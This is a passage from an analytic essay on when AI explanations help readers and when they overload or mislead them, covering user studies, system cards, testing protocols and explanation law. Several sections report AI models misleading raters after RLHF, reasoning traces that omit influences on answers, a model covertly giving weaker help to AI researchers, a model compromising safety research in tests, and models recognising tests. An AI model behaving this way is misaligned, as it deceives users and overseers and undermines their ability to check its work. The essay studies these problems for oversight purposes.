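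The highlighted path measurably reduced false acceptance in the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, but not in small or medium ones. Solving one of the largest mazes alone takes a lot of effort, while following a coloured line until it hits a wall takes little. People can easily solve a small maze themselves, so the line saves them hardly any work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by proposing that people check an answer only if checking seems worth the effort. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then gains 10 cents on average if a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent if it earns one cent, and few people would bother for that. When the researchers offered these two rewards, people accepted wrong answers less often with the larger one.

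Another group saw the path written as a list of steps, such as "left, up, right". The list gave the same route as the highlighted line, but readers had to trace it on the maze themselves. People who got the list were no less likely to accept a wrong answer than people who got no explanation. Of the explanations in these experiments, the list is most like the forty-page loan contract.

In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, to make errors impossible to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people do not follow an AI when they can see it is wrong.

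The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may show no such error. For example, it can cite a false fact in a logical argument, so the reader has to look outside the explanation to find the mistake.

Logic puzzles may be closer to mazes, since the question contains what a reader needs to check the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Everyone saw GPT-5's answers, six of which were right. With the answers alone, people accepted 62.5 percent of the right ones and corrected 27.5 percent of the wrong ones. With GPT-5's explanations as well, they accepted 89.2 percent and corrected 47.5 percent, and got 72.5 percent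 of all the questions right, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5 alone.

The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, either text or a map of the parts of the image that mattered to the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 percent of wrong answers, the lowest figure of any group with AI help, although the differences between these groups were not quite significant.

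The contrast could arise because some explanations are harder to check than others. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes, as with the written directions for the maze. However, Cohen and colleagues did not measure this effort, and a different model explained the visual puzzles. Ease of checking also cannot fully explain the results. Explanations written by experts for the same LSAT questions led people to accept 68.3 percent of right answers and correct 36.2 percent of wrong ones, much worse than the results with GPT-5's explanations. Each group had only 20 people, so GPT-5's results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

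Better presentation can make a written argument easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who used an interactive display of a model's reasoning identified the exact faulty step 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for people who read it as ordinary text. But they were looking for errors, much as consumers in a test of a mortgage form are looking for answers to questions about it, and someone who only wants an answer from the model may never open the display.

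Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong 40 or 50 percent of the time, so that researchers had enough errors to study. Current models make far fewer mistakes on many everyday questions, so people have fewer wrong answers to accept but also less reason to look for them. If the AI in the maze experiment were wrong only one time in fifty, checking a 50-cent answer would gain one cent on average, and people might not read even a highlighted path. At the same error rate, checking a decision on which a mistake would cost $10,000 is worth up to $200 of effort, so a reader could reasonably spend an hour on an explanation that would expose an error.

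## Who gains when an AI explanation overloads its reader?

The researchers in these experiments had nothing to gain when someone accepted a wrong answer, but people who write real explanations sometimes do. The lender with the forty-page contract keeps $600 if borrowers overlook the fee. The lender also chooses the contract's wording, and its readers cannot tell how much shorter it could have been. Much the same may be true of a deployer that explains a refusal or a developer that reports on its own model. A model has no money at stake, but its training can also push it toward explanations that overload the reader.

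### Deployers

An applicant who cannot follow a bank's reasons for refusing a loan cannot contest them. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and spends $200 reviewing each complaint. If 5 percent of those people complain after a plain letter and 1 percent after a confusing one, sending confusing letters saves the bank $80,000 a year.

The bank does not always gain from confusing letters, however. Some people complain because the system made a mistake, and a bank that corrects it gains a customer it wanted. If 100 of the 400 missing complaints would have led to loans worth $1,000 each to the bank, the confusing letters cost it $20,000 overall. The bank's motive to confuse is strongest when the true reason could lead to a lawsuit, such as when the system relied on a protected characteristic.

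Competition gives deployers even less reason to be clear about refusals than about prices, because people compare interest rates but hardly anyone chooses a bank by how well it explains refusals. Some readers cannot choose the deployer at all. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that gives some US judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Defendants cannot inspect the method because it is a trade secret, although anyone with statistical training could assess it if it were disclosed.

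Deployers defend this kind of secrecy by saying that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think courts and regulators should not take such claims at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for others can pursue their own interests unseen, as a manager might at shareholders' expense. Cofone and Strandburg treat deployers and developers as agents of the public, to varying degrees, and argue that secrecy can hide their bias or carelessness. They also define gaming narrowly. A loan applicant who pays off some debt after learning that it led to a refusal is not gaming the system, because paying it off makes them a better borrower.

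Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at a system's errors first. Suppose 800 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay and 200 would not. The bank's system refuses 160 of the good borrowers, or 20 percent, but accepts only four of the bad ones, or 2 percent. They would require further disclosure when errors are this lopsided, or when error rates differ widely between social groups, unless the bank can justify the pattern. The bank might well have a justification, since a default may cost far more than a missed loan. It would have to estimate the 20 percent figure, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

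Their article is about secrecy, but the proposal is also useful against overload. A deployer required by law to answer can still hide a reason in a long answer, but two error rates are hard to hide.

Even a clear explanation may be unreliable. Many deployers use software to estimate which facts about an applicant mattered most, and that software can be made to give misleading results.

### Models

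In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce more of the kinds of answers they rate highly. Suppose raters catch 80 percent of the errors in plain answers but only 50 percent of those in dense ones. They would then approve 20 percent of wrong answers that are plain and 50 percent of those that are dense. Training on these ratings would encourage the model to be dense when it is wrong, even though nobody intended that.

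In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the results. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted incorrect work by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. It also made the programs harder to read.

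In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the 2024 paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 paper is still useful as an early account of how such training could lead a model to mislead people, but its figures are poor evidence of how often this happens.

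Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model's reasoning traces are denser and contain more jargon than those of earlier models. In one test, a Chinese word appeared in the middle of an English sentence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) states that OpenAI has reported a notable decline for its model GPT-6 Astra in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a trace.

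Raters' approval may have little to do with these changes. If training rewards only a model's final answer, the trace could drift away from ordinary English without benefiting anyone. A dense trace is also not necessarily misleading. Anthropic found that illegible traces were more common than in three earlier models, but traces that gave a false impression of the answer were not.

A deployer's instructions can also lead a model to overload people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than giving it a basic instruction to persuade.

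The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions, although nobody had told it to say anything false. A model that has to keep supplying facts may run short of true ones, and the user has more claims to check in the same time. Whoever wrote the instructions gains from the added persuasiveness. But these models were arguing for a political position, and a model that explains an answer to a neutral question may behave differently.

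A long trace can also omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent.

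The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, by about 43 percent for Claude and 27 percent for R1, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. But the extra text may not have served to hide anything, since a model might write more when a question is hard or when the hinted answer is difficult to justify. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

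### Developers and their system cards

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The card was 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). In the introduction to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic attributes the decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

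Six days after the launch, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a scathing post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that only seven of the 244 pages dealt with this danger. Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws appeared only in a separate blog post and a press announcement. The seven pages gave no count of the flaws and no breakdown by severity.

The post also criticised the card's main demonstration. In a test based on the Firefox browser, the model turned known bugs into fully working attacks in 72.4 percent of 250 attempts. Without the two bugs easiest to exploit, its success rate was 4.4 percent.

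The page count is correct. By comparison, the alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, takes up 91 pages, and a section on the model's welfare takes up 39. Someone who read only the card could not have judged whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. But Anthropic said it wrote the card to document the model, and it referred readers to the blog post for details of the model's hacking skills. It also had a good reason not to describe unfixed flaws, although it could have counted them without helping attackers.

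Nothing here shows that Anthropic added the other 237 pages to distract from weak evidence, and its claims about the model had some substance. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

A later Anthropic card, released with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, is a better example of a hidden fact. In its 319 pages, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

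By the next day critics had publicised the passage, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted it at length. A day later Anthropic apologised in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company also made the restriction visible, and now openly sends these requests to an older model.

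A review of the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the disclosure "buried" but also gives a reason to keep the restriction invisible. If users can see when it applies, people who want to evade it can keep rewording a request until it gets through, and the company then has to block more legitimate work. Hiding the restriction could have benefited honest users as well as Anthropic. The review still concludes that hiding it was unacceptable, because people would start to suspect sabotage whenever they got a strange answer.

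The passage was in the introduction, under the heading "Novel safeguards", so it was easier to find than the charge the lender hid on page 38. But most people who use a chatbot probably never open its system card. They learned about the restriction because a few readers found it and told everyone else. An informed minority failed to discipline software sellers partly because each reader could only refuse to buy, which gave them much less influence than a reader who can embarrass a company in public.

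### Comparing cards from different developers

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the best test results, for example because they depend on Anthropic's internal tests or on very large computing budgets. Simula found similar practices across the industry, but it also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data.

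Simula's more serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. But the institute's first conclusion in the card is that Mythos 5 never did so in unprompted tests. The higher rate therefore probably comes from tests in which the institute started the model partway through a run where it was already compromising the research. A summary that mentioned only one of these results would mislead readers.

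The criticism is less convincing for self-harm. Simula found a decline there too, but Anthropic mentions it in the executive summary. The summary first rated the risk of the model acting against people's intentions "low", while the body of the card rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after publication. The mistake made the model sound more dangerous, so a wish to reassure readers cannot explain it. More likely, the card was too long for its authors to keep consistent.

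Even honest cards can be hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about their models' reasoning traces. All three publish relevant results, but Anthropic defines and measures some concepts differently. A customer looking for the model with the most informative traces therefore faces a similar problem to a borrower comparing lenders that each split their fees differently. The differences may be innocent, since the field is young and has no agreed standard, but a developer with poor results also has little reason to want a standard.

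### Experts who use the detail

The best defence of long cards is that experts use them. In April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through much of the Mythos Preview card section by section in *Claude Mythos*. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company said this was far too little to double the pace of AI progress, its threshold for greater concern. Mowshowitz used the figures to question whether the threshold was too high. An Anthropic employee also invited readers to point out passages that gave a misleading impression.

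Critics need the detail too. The 4.4 percent success rate that flyingpenguin used to criticize Anthropic came from the card, and a shorter card might have included only the 72.4 percent figure.

But even experts don't read everything. Mowshowitz skipped the April card's section on hacking, which he thought was the wrong place to look for that evidence. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also acknowledges skipping parts of the 319-page card. Length therefore means that fewer people will check any given page, but it does not by itself show that a developer is concealing something.

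### Lists of training data

Developers may have more to gain from overload when they disclose their training data. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to publish summaries of this data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these laws often require information that cannot serve the laws' purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs a way to search the training data, but the laws require only general descriptions.

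Enforcement in California adds to the problem because a violation carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500, while a full and honest list of sources could help copyright owners sue the developer for far more. A developer might reasonably decide that a vague answer is cheaper, even if it breaks the law.

Shen and colleagues predict that some developers will technically comply by listing thousands of sources in no useful order, or by writing a vague phrase such as "publicly available online content". They have not measured how often this happens. Their closest precedent is a US rule that made food companies declare sesame, a common allergen. More foods then listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. Caution about the rules could likewise lead developers to overload readers without any wish to deceive, as with the long lists of risk factors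 in company reports.

### Where the comparison with firms fails

A bank's managers know whether they wanted applicants to misunderstand a letter, even if nobody can prove it. It is much less clear what it would mean for a language model to want this. Investigators can look for a company's motive in its internal messages or the bonuses it pays. For a model, they would have to find out what its training rewarded, and developers publish little about that.

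Researchers can more easily find out whether complexity was necessary in a model's explanation than in a company's report. Nobody can see the plainer report that managers might have written, so Bushee, Gow and Taylor had to estimate how complicated the managers' language needed to be. But a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, request a shorter answer, or change one fact and see what happens, as Chen and colleagues did with their hints.

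Unlike a borrower with a contract, someone who gets a confusing answer from a chatbot can also ask for a simpler one or try a different model. For the review of the Fable 5 card, an older Claude model answered questions about the card. These options make overload less of a problem for people who know what they are looking for. They would not have helped Fable 5's users under the original restriction, because someone who received a deliberately weakened answer would not have known there was anything to ask about.

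The most important difference is that an AI explanation may be false as well as complicated. Rost argues that disclosure can fix the secrecy around a program like COMPAS, but not the problems of advanced models that can detect tests and behave differently during them. A developer could publish an honest, readable account of its tests and still mislead people about how the model behaves in use. Rost rated only six cases, without a second rater, and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 often recognises tests, and that this does not always show in its reasoning.

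The forty-page contract is at least accurate. Suppose a borrower asks the lender's chatbot for the total rather than reading the contract, and the chatbot omits the charge on page 38 and answers "$483" instead of $600. This answer is shorter and clearer than the contract, but wrong. The borrower can still check it against the contract, while someone who asks a model why it turned them down may have nothing to check the answer against.

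## How can one test whether an explanation is usable?

The chatbot's answer of "$483" might well satisfy a borrower, but it could lead them to sign for a loan that costs more than they think. To find out whether an explanation works, a tester has to look at what readers do after reading it.

An explanation is usable if it helps a reader make a better decision in the time they have. A chatbot user may have to decide whether to accept an answer, a refused applicant whether to contest the refusal, and an engineer whether a result contains an error. An explanation that an auditor can use after an afternoon of reading may not help a customer who has two minutes.

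Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, measure an explanation's usefulness by how well a task goes after someone uses the explanation. When the explanation recommends an action, they multiply the chance that people follow the advice by the benefit of following it. Suppose 60 percent of refused applicants would follow advice worth $500 to them, and 20 percent would follow harder advice worth $2,000. The harder advice scores higher, at $400 per applicant compared with $300, even though only a third as many people follow it.

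Kenny and colleagues also list engagement as a purpose, such as making people more eager to see a film that a website recommends. An explanation can increase engagement through persuasion alone, so engagement isn't evidence of usability unless people also end up with films they like better.

### Scores, ratings and checklists

A readability score can't replace testing decisions, because it would be the same whether an explanation said "$483" or "$600". Testing decisions takes more work than calculating the score, which a computer can do in less than a second.

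Language models can now grade a text for plausibility and coherence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) took a method of explaining electricity forecasts that had earned high grades of this kind and tested whether its explanations helped readers with five tasks. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any task. In one, readers chose which of four ranges a forecast's error fell in. They were right 41.7 percent of the time with the figures alone and 39.2 percent when they also had an explanation. The readers were also language models, so the study is weak evidence about people, but it is a good reason not to treat a high quality score as proof of usefulness.

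Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for various imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases in seven and a half minutes, then did ten more without help. During practice, a third got useful explanations, such as that someone with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most, which the answer on the screen already implied. The rest got no explanations.

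In the test, people's choices were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. People who did well in the test did rate the practice as better preparation, but a rating that depends on performance is a poor way to tell which explanation someone read.

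The same researchers found a similar pattern in a chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). People who read empty remarks such as "This move is the most advantageous" had the highest average score during practice and the lowest in the later test. Their survey answers did not differ significantly from anyone else's. The scores are less reliable than those for Social Security, because the researchers discarded almost half of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes.

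A completeness checklist fails in another way. The forty-page loan contract would pass one because it contains all four charges. Mei and colleagues similarly argue that requiring model cards does not ensure that their contents are relevant or that readers understand them. Checklists and formulas can also favor the wrong content. Kenny and colleagues note that researchers often grade advice to refused applicants by how few facts the applicant would have to change. On that measure, "earn $40,000 more" scores better than "pay off your credit card and apply again in three months".

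### A protocol

The protocol below is a proposal. Published experiments supply most of its parts, but the combination is new.

1. **Fix the decision and the material fact.** Before seeing the explanation, the tester writes down what the reader has to decide and which fact should affect it.
2. **Recruit real readers.** For a refusal letter, these are people who have recently applied for credit.
3. **Collect right and wrong outputs.** About half should be wrong, as in many earlier experiments. Palod and colleagues gave everyone the same four questions and drew four more at random for each person. The shared questions made the groups comparable, and the random ones kept the result from depending on a handful of problems.
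4. **Divide the readers at random into three groups.** One group gets only the output, another also gets the explanation, and a third gets an empty text of the same length instead.
5. **Set a time limit.** The tester should base it on how long people spend on such texts in ordinary life. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the evidence and the explanation disappeared when time ran out, and participants had to decide.
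6. **Ask for a decision, and pay for good ones.** Readers should be able to say that they want to check further, as they could in the fact-checking experiment. Anyone who ignores the explanation stays in the results, because real readers ignore explanations too.
7. **Take the text away and ask about the material fact.** This comes after the decision, since a question such as "What are the total fees?" would tell readers what to look for.
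8. **Report the acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.**

A tester could give readers a bank's refusal letter and the imaginary applicant's papers. In half the cases, the refusal would rest on an error, such as counting a debt that the papers show the applicant has repaid. A usable letter would lead readers to contest those refusals more often than the sound ones.

A test needs two control groups, one that gets no explanation and one that gets an empty explanation. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most experiments compared an explanation only with no explanation, so they couldn't show whether readers responded to the content or just to the presence of text. But an empty text can itself increase readers' errors, which makes a poor explanation look good by comparison. In the Social Security experiment, useful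 explanations cut the average error by about half a year compared with empty ones, but by only a third of a year compared with none.

Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict what the AI will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants guessed how an AI would classify graphs, with feedback on the first 20 but not the next 20. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines a similar question for language models. Prediction matters to someone who uses a system every day, but testing it can't replace testing whether an explanation helps people make decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model priced apartments made them better at predicting its prices but worse at correcting its mistakes.

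### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Without an explanation, readers accept 70 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. With a long explanation, they accept 85 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones.

| | No explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 630 | 765 |
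| Wrong answers rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Correct decisions in total | 690 (69%) | 805 (80.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 60 |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 25 points |

A developer could truthfully advertise that the explanation raises readers' accuracy by 11.5 points, even though it leads them to accept 50 percent more wrong answers. Readers who accepted every answer would score 90 percent without telling right answers from wrong ones. In this example, the explanation raises accuracy whenever the system is right more than about 57 percent of the time. If the system were right only half the time, the explanation would lower accuracy from 65 to 62.5 percent.

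The explanation prevents 135 rejections of right answers but adds 20 acceptances of wrong ones, so it does more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 6.75 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a medical answer but is unlikely for a film recommendation. A tester who reports only overall accuracy treats both mistakes as equally harmful.

The gap between the two percentages depends partly on how willing readers are to accept any answer, so the fall in discrimination may not reflect a loss of ability. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The theory assumes that readers' impressions of right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves, and that readers accept an answer when their impression of it exceeds a certain threshold. On those assumptions,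 the two groups in the example are equally good at telling right from wrong (d′, the theory's measure of this ability, is 0.78 for both), and the explanation has only lowered the threshold.

A tester could check this by asking readers how confident they are in each answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did. If the explanation has only made readers more willing to accept answers, they will be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one just as often as before. It would then have persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If an uninformative text of the same length had a similar effect, the explanation's content is unlikely to be the cause.

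### A writer paid to hide the fact

An explanation that passes such a test may come from someone who wanted readers to understand it. The law professor Lauren Willis argues in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) that firms will find ways around a disclosure once the experiment ends, however well it does in the laboratory. A tester could hire people to look for those ways in advance.

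One test would give several writers the same facts and disclosure rule. Half would earn a bonus if readers learn the material fact, and the other half if readers miss it. Writers would get their bonus only if an independent checker, who doesn't know how each writer is paid, agreed that the text follows the rule and contains nothing false. For example, if the rule required a bank to give "all the reasons" for a refusal, a writer paid when readers miss the decisive reason might put it seventh in a list of nine.

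The difference between the two groups of readers measures how much room the rule leaves for concealment. Suppose 90 percent of readers can state the total fee after reading an honest writer's loan contract, but only 35 percent can after reading a hostile writer's. If a second rule, which requires a box for the total, changes those figures to 90 and 85 percent, it has closed most of the gap. Testing only honest writers' contracts would have given 90 percent under both rules.

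This condition is also a proposal, although Jin and colleagues did something similar with numbers, paying senders more if receivers guessed too high. The result would probably understate the danger, because a large company can try hundreds of versions on real customers, while a hired writer has only a few hours and no customers to try them on. A tester could narrow that difference by having a language model write many versions that obey the rule and testing the most misleading ones.

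### Cutting the text

Shortening an explanation is a simple way to find out how much of its complexity is unnecessary. An editor who didn't write the text cuts it by, say, half, keeping the facts that seem to matter. The tester then gives some readers the full version and others the short one, with the same time limit.

If decisions get worse, the editor has removed something readers needed. If they stay the same, those readers didn't need the missing half for that decision. If they improve, the full text was overloading people. In the forty-page contract, an editor could cut everything about fees except "Total fees: $600" and see whether borrowers choose worse loans.

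A small experiment that finds no difference doesn't show that the text is surplus, because it might have missed one. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a loss of that size. Shymanski and colleagues did this when they compared empty explanations with no explanation. They treated the two groups' errors as equivalent only if the data ruled out an average difference of half a year or more.

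Some readers may need text that others don't. A paragraph on how a bank tested its scoring system won't help an applicant contest a refusal, but an auditor may need it. The test should cover each important group of readers before anyone deletes a passage, and a passage that helps only specialists can go in an appendix. A writer may also include surplus text without meaning to confuse anyone.

### How many readers, and which

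Changes in discrimination are hard to detect because they combine four acceptance rates, each of them uncertain. A tester would need about 2,600 judgements for each rate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 30 to 25 points in the worked example, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If every reader judged ten right answers and ten wrong ones, that would take about 260 readers per group. The test would need more readers if some were much more discerning than others, or if the explanation helped with some questions and misled on others.

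With 25 readers per group and eight answers each, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, a tester could reliably detect only a change of about 25 points or more. The rise in false acceptance from 40 to 60 percent is easier to detect, requiring about 95 judgements of wrong answers per group. These judgements should come from many more than ten readers, because one trusting person might accept every answer.

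Testing with equal numbers of right and wrong answers requires fewer readers, but it may make them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. To check for this, a smaller second group could judge answers that are wrong at the system's real error rate. If this group accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers than the main group did, the main experiment would be underestimating how often readers accept wrong answers.

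The results should also be reported separately for experts and lay readers. If an explanation raised discrimination by 20 points among experts and lowered it by 10 among everyone else, a sample with one expert in three would show no change. Palod and colleagues' figures may reflect such a split. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 58.9 percent of judgements were correct with a reasoning trace and 46.7 percent without one. Among those who said they knew the answer, 63.6 percent were correct with a trace and 80 percent without. These groups were small, and people had sorted themselves into them.

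Expertise in one field may not help someone understand an explanation from another. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) showed legal experts several standard kinds of AI explanation for a credit decision. Nine experts completed the questionnaire, and six of them also gave interviews. They found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. They tended to judge whether an explanation complied with European data protection law by whether it would let someone exercise their rights, which is close to a test of usability. If legal experts struggle with these explanations, refused applicants are unlikely to do better, but only a test on applicants could confirm that.

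### AI stand-ins for readers

Recruiting hundreds of people for every draft is slow, so researchers have tried using language models as readers. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 models adapted versions of five human experiments and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. On a scale from -1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), the average agreement was 0.65.

A model can rank explanations correctly even if it gets every score wrong. In one of the human experiments, people scored 63.6 percent on a test after one kind of explanation and 61.4 percent after another. A model that underestimated both scores by 20 points would still rank the explanations correctly, but one that underestimated the higher score by 23 points and the lower by 20 would reverse them. Stand-ins are therefore least dependable when testers most need help, which is when two explanations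 are almost equally good.

The average of 0.65 is also less impressive than it looks, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, and half of all possible rankings of three conditions correlate positively with the true one. Two recent Claude models agreed well with people in four of the experiments but had a correlation of -0.5 in the fifth. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 simulated responses, but they chose that number by how well a model's ranking agreed with its own full results, not with people's.

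*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reports worse results. Wang and Hu used LLMs to try to reproduce an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The best stand-in's rates of reliance were off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no variation between subjects would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat with new people would be off by about 3.5. They tested only open models, so the leading commercial ones may do better.

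These errors matter because a usability test has to measure the actual rate of false acceptance, not just rank explanations by it. Overload may be even harder to simulate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews comparisons of language models with people, which often find that the models follow theories of rational choice more closely. A borrower with other things to do would abandon a forty-page contract on page 3, but a model can take in all of it, so a simulation would probably underestimate how much harm the length does.

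Stand-ins are still useful for sorting drafts. They could pick the ten most misleading of a thousand hostile versions, and the tester would then give those ten to people. Kenny and colleagues likewise intend their method to complement tests on people.

### Once the test is known

A company that knows the test questions in advance can write its explanation to answer only those. If the test covers only the total fee, a lender can print "$600" in large type and bury the penalty for repaying early. One remedy is to draw the questions at random from a longer list of material facts. If each test draws five questions from a list of twenty, a hidden fact has a 25 percent chance of being covered in any one test and a 68 percent chance of being covered at least once in four tests.

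The company should not choose the readers or the outputs either, since it could pick experienced customers or errors that anyone would notice. Willis proposes that independent testers question random samples of a firm's real customers, and repeat this as marketing and products change. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, she points to a precedent in US medicine. Before a prescription drug can go on general sale over the counter, the manufacturer offers it in a few places, and testers check whether buyers have the right symptoms and take the drug as the label directs. The purchases are real, so the test includes people who never read the label.

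Some models can recognise a test, so a model that writes its own explanations might explain itself more carefully to a tester than to a customer. With customers' permission, testers can reduce this risk by showing readers answers and explanations from records of ordinary use instead of asking the model for new ones.

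## What should a legal duty to explain require?

A deployer has little reason to run such tests unless the law rewards clear explanations or punishes confusing ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), US credit law and the EU's AI Act already entitle people to some account of an automated decision. None of them requires testing explanations on readers, but they deal with overload differently.

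### Neither a formula nor every step

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had given her a poor automated assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). When she asked the company how it had scored her, it said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". *Explaining Credit Scores*, by Langenbucher and Bauer, reports that the score the company showed her indicated excellent credit.

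An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed her more information. The Vienna authority that had to enforce the ruling then decided the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She went to another court, which asked an expert what she needed. The expert said this included the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The company would also have to disclose a year of other people's scores from the same calculation, so that she could check its answers.

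In February 2025 the Court of Justice rejected both vague and overly complex explanations of automated decisions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) summarises the judgment as holding that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and they can't do that without understanding them.

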